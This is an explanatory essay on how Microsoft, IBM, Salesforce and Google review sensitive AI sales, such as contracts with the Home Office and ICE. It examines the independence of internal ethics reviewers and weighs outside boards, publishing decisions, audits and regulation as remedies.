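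The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has taken the matter to Ireland's data protection regulator, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The regulator might be able to demand evidence that Covington never examined.

Microsoft says that the ministry is a commercial customer under the same terms as any other, that customer privacy limited what investigators could look at, and that the company is now improving its checks. In May 2025 it said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. It neither repeats nor withdraws that judgement in its final summary.

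Privacy is a fair reason for not opening the ministry's files, but a weaker one for publishing so little of what Covington found in Microsoft's own records. The summary covers the findings in a few sentences, so readers cannot tell which of The Guardian's other claims the evidence supported or contradicted.

### IBM and the Home Office

IBM's case is mainly about whether a restriction lasts. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that IBM would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition. He also said IBM opposed using any such technology, including other companies' products, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

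Three years later, IBM signed a contract to run and extend a biometric matching platform for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration and policing. The work has five stages (Home Office, 2023). It begins with fingerprint searches for law enforcement, then moves immigration and passport records, including faces, onto the platform, and ends with facial matching for law enforcement. The contract is worth £54.7 million and runs to June 2028, with an option to extend it by three years.

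The platform compares one person's photo with many stored images. In September 2020, IBM itself described this "one-to-many" matching as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" or other abuses, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it.

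IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photos. The platform could not accept video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need.

The disagreement is largely about what "general purpose" means. IBM used the term in a 2020 policy paper without defining it, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. A platform built for one ministry is arguably not general purpose. But if IBM meant only products that any customer could buy, its promise to stop selling them never covered large custom projects for police forces.

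IBM may not supply the face recognition algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes tests of an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national facial matching service. It is unclear whether that service will run on IBM's platform. If it does, using Idemia's algorithm would not settle the argument, because Krishna's letter also covered harmful uses of other companies' technology.

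Microsoft's restriction on face recognition for American police is much easier to check. In June 2020 the company said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use. When Wilding asked in 2023, a spokeswoman pointed to a policy that still prohibited state and local police from using the Azure face service. That policy names the product and the customers but does not cover police outside the United States.

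Neither Wilding nor IBM mentions the company's ethics board in the article, so it is unclear whether the board reviewed the Home Office contract. Police face matching is hard to describe as low risk, so under IBM's published procedure the case should have gone to the board. If the board approved the contract, it would be useful to compare its reasons with those for refusing fever detection.

### Salesforce and US immigration enforcement

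Salesforce began working with immigration authorities before it had an ethics office. The US border agency became a customer in March 2018, and that summer chief executive Marc Benioff rejected employees' calls to cancel the contract. Salesforce instead pledged $1 million to help affected families, as Fortune (2018) reported.

In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Salesforce documents about possible work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In a memo dated 26 August, Salesforce offered to help ICE hire 10,000 officers and agents quickly. A separate presentation outlined how AI could analyse reports to the agency's tip line and support investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*. A spreadsheet listed ICE "opportunities", Salesforce's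 term for possible contracts.

Salesforce confirmed that the documents were authentic but declined to comment in detail, according to The American Bazaar. It said that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations and that other technology companies had contracts with ICE. Neither point addresses whether this use of AI was acceptable.

At a company event in February 2026, Benioff joked about deporting international employees. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking him to cancel any potential business with ICE. They worried that the agency could use Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, to process tip-line reports automatically. According to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, they argued that this could violate the company's own ethical use policies.

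Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported that employees at Google and Palantir raised similar concerns about ICE, and that the French company Capgemini announced it would sell its US subsidiary, which had a contract with the agency. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reported that it was still unclear in September whether Salesforce had dropped its own plans. About 100 people protested outside the company's annual conference that month, demanding, among other things, that it cancel its ICE contracts.

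The documents show what Salesforce offered ICE, but not what ICE bought or how the agency used it, so they do not establish that anyone broke the acceptable use policy. They do raise a question about the first test, because none of these reports mentions the Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The office reviews products, so it may have reviewed Agentforce without seeing the proposal to sell it to ICE.

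## How independent the reviewers are

At all four companies, the people who can refuse a sale work for the company that would earn money from it. Outsiders cannot see how freely these reviewers decide, but they can try to find out who appoints them and can remove them, who writes the rules they apply, whether they can stop a sale that a business unit wants, whether they include anyone from outside the company, and whether the company publishes their decisions.

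### What the four companies disclose

Each company chooses its own reviewers, and none describes a rule against reassigning or dismissing a reviewer over an unpopular decision. IBM's board consists of department leaders, and Microsoft draws its Champs partly from sales teams, so some reviewers presumably answer to managers who could miss their targets if a project is refused.

The companies also write the rules that their reviewers apply. At Microsoft and Salesforce, the office that sets AI policy also runs the reviews. At IBM, the most senior leaders help set how much risk its ethics board may accept. At Google, Jen Gennai helped write the AI Principles in 2017 and founded the Responsible Innovation team a year later to apply them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Reviewers who drafted a rule know what it was meant to prevent, but that knowledge is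 of little help if executives can rewrite the rule.

Microsoft, Google and IBM have each refused at least one project, but these refusals are limited evidence that their reviewers are independent. The committee that rejected Google's credit-scoring project belonged to Google Cloud, the unit that wanted the business, so Cloud was restraining itself. No public case involves a business unit that contested a refusal and was overruled.

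Of the four companies, only Salesforce describes having outside members, and they only advise. All four choose which decisions to make public, and none publishes a full record of its decisions with reasons.

### Google's week-long outside council

Google tried to bring in outsiders in late March 2019. Its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council: five academics, a former US diplomat, the head of a company that works on unmanned systems, and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to discuss hard questions such as face recognition at four meetings that year, and Google planned to publish a summary.

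*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that two of the appointments were controversial and that employees petitioned Google to remove those members. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. On 4 April, about a week after announcing the council, Google added a note to the announcement saying it was ending the council. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

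Google picked every member of the council and could easily end it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee should usually choose a board's first members, and that the board should then choose their successors. This method might have produced a less divisive council. But a council made up only of people Google's employees liked would not have been very independent either.

### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

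The Responsible Innovation team did much of Google's reviewing for about five years. In January 2024, WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that Gennai had suddenly left her role as the team's leader and that Google was splitting up the team of about 30. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. Google moved 90 percent of the team to its trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

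Google said the work would continue in a stronger form and that the move put the team at the centre of its trust and safety efforts. That April, Google added in *Building for our AI future* that it was investing more in AI testing there and that the changes made responsibility clearer.

The reorganisation may have improved some reviews. Digital Watch notes that most product teams had never had to consult the old team, whereas Google now requires a review before launch. There is also no evidence that Google broke up the team because of a decision the team had made. Still, Google moved its main group of ethics reviewers out of their old structure without saying how reviews under the AI Principles would work.

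In August 2026 Google announced that it would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

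The concern about lobbying is reasonable but not new, since the Responsible Innovation team had also belonged to global affairs. The loss of contact with the engineers may matter more. In 2024, Google had moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

### The pledges on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025, when it replaced its principles with three broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

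Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, does not mention the two pledges. It explains the revision by saying that AI has grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that countries are competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. It also says that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

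Under the old rules, a reviewer who objected to a weapons project could point to a ban. Now the reviewer has to argue that the risks are too great, possibly against senior executives who see the project as a large contract and a service to national security. A test that weighs benefits against risks can still lead to a refusal, but it gives the reviewer a much weaker basis for objecting.

In April 2026, Google made a deal that lets the US military use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes an internal campaign to stop the company from accepting a military deal with no restrictions on "killer robots or mass surveillance". The old pledges did not cover all military work, so they might not have ruled out the deal, but they would have given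 reviewers grounds to insist on limits.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

In March 2023, Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team studied the possible harms of AI systems and advised product teams on how to apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Uses program. Mackie (2023) reports in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that Ethics and Society had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, before Microsoft moved many of them to other parts of the company.

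Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work". Microsoft said it had spent several years building responsible AI work into its product and design teams, and that hundreds of employees now worked on AI ethics across the company.

Microsoft's reviews therefore continued after the cut, but the company lost people who could have spotted a problem during design, before anyone filled in a form. Ethics staff spread among product teams are closer to the work, but they also report to the managers whose products they may need to criticise.

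*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that, in a leaked recording, executives told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing the company to put OpenAI's technology into its products as fast as possible. Scott also co-leads the council that oversees the Sensitive Uses program, so he is responsible for both speed and caution, though this does not show that he ever weakened a review.

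### What researchers have found

Critics call some of this work ethics washing, meaning that it serves mainly to improve a company's image or ward off regulation. The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. A company may reorganise its ethics staff to get better reviews or to face fewer objections, and its announcement will be much the same in either case. Researchers have instead asked the people who do the work what happens when they raise a problem.

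The early interview studies describe ethics staff with little formal power. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. One interviewee said a discussion they had taken part in about whether to accept a client's project was never really about ethics but "more about the mechanics and politics". Metcalf and colleagues concluded that companies risked absorbing ethics into older beliefs that markets reward the right things, that technology can solve most problems, and that talented people deserve to be in charge.

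For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that incentives worked against responsible AI, and that companies acted only under outside pressure. At a workshop where the researchers presented early results, one recommendation was that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a project.

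*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. It found a gap between what companies promised and what their teams did. Product managers held the power, and ethics workers could seldom require a change before launch, so they relied on persuasion. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion needs, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

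Some interviewees also felt personally at risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Yet Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because some workers got products changed. Their success depended heavily on whom they knew and who was willing to listen.

These interviews are now dated. The best recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people working in the industry. Since about 2023, studies have found more specialist jobs, regular testing, internal audits and oversight boards. In one of them, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

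But more than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Formal review boards are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that hardly change what it builds. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though their criticism is not about Microsoft in particular.

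This research has two major weaknesses. First, interviews are by far the most common method, so much of the evidence is what employees told researchers, and people with a grievance may be more eager to talk. The interviews could also understate problems, since many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Second, most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, whereas much of what Microsoft and Google now review is generative.

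### The argument against self-review

The main argument against letting companies review themselves has three premises:

1. The company bears the cost when its reviewers refuse a sale.
2. The company controls the reviewers' jobs, budgets and rules.
3. The company keeps the record and decides what to publish.

Outsiders therefore cannot rely on a company's review when it declares a product acceptable, even if every reviewer is honest.

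The first premise is true but incomplete, because approving a harmful product can also be expensive. An interviewee in *Owning Ethics* said that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot. That incentive works only if the harm becomes public and people trace it to the company, which won't happen if, for example, a bank customer never learns why an algorithm rejected their loan application.

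The events at Google and Microsoft support the second premise. In six years, Google ended an outside council, split up its main review team and rewrote the rules that team had applied. A company's control over its reviewers does not decide every case, since reviewers have refused projects anyway. But outsiders cannot tell how many other refusals the reviewers considered and decided against.

The third premise matters most, because if outsiders could read every decision and the reasons for it, they could judge the reasoning regardless of who paid the reviewers. Outsiders now see only a handful of cases that the companies picked.

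Internal review has advantages. Insiders see a product while its design is still easy to change, and the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when teams consulted them early. Insiders can also get information more easily, while Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board may take longer to obtain it and to understand how the company works. Companies can also act before any law applies, as Microsoft did in 2020 when it restricted face recognition for US police.

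These are strong reasons for a company to have internal reviewers, but they don't rebut the argument, because a review can prevent harm without giving outsiders any way to confirm that it did.

### Outside members, publication, audits and law

An outside board can have real power. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its Oversight Board through a trust, and the board can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding, and they expected few companies to give up that much control. Even when a board's decisions are binding, a company that ignores them usually risks no more than a claim for breach of contract.

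Members who can only advise have no leverage except resigning, which they can do only once. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan.

Publishing decisions would be cheaper and would directly address the third premise. Companies can fairly object that a full account could expose a customer's plans or a trade secret. But they could leave out names and technical details, as Google did when it described its credit-scoring refusal, and still report how many projects they refused and why. Publication alone would not reveal cases that nobody submitted for review, and reviewers may write more cautiously if they know outsiders will read their reasons.

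Auditors could look for the missing cases if they could see the company's sales and product records as well as its review files. Deng and colleagues argue, however, that evaluations funded by a company are "not truly independent", because the company chooses what to assess and on what terms. The same limit applies to the law firm that Microsoft hired to investigate its Israeli contracts. Auditors may also have little effect. In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

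A legal duty is the only one of these remedies that a company cannot cancel. It can also give reviewers more influence, because executives usually take a warning about breaking the law more seriously than an appeal to principle. Deng and colleagues found that companies often hire staff and write policies when they merely expect regulation.

Badly written laws can produce little but paperwork. After the United States banned discrimination at work, many employers set up procedures that courts accepted as proof of good faith, even where their treatment of staff had not changed. To avoid a repeat, Deng and colleagues recommend making companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found. A regulator that could inspect a sample of review files could check those answers while leaving the early, detailed work to insiders. It would need enough technical staff to understand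 the files, and access to customers' confidential plans.
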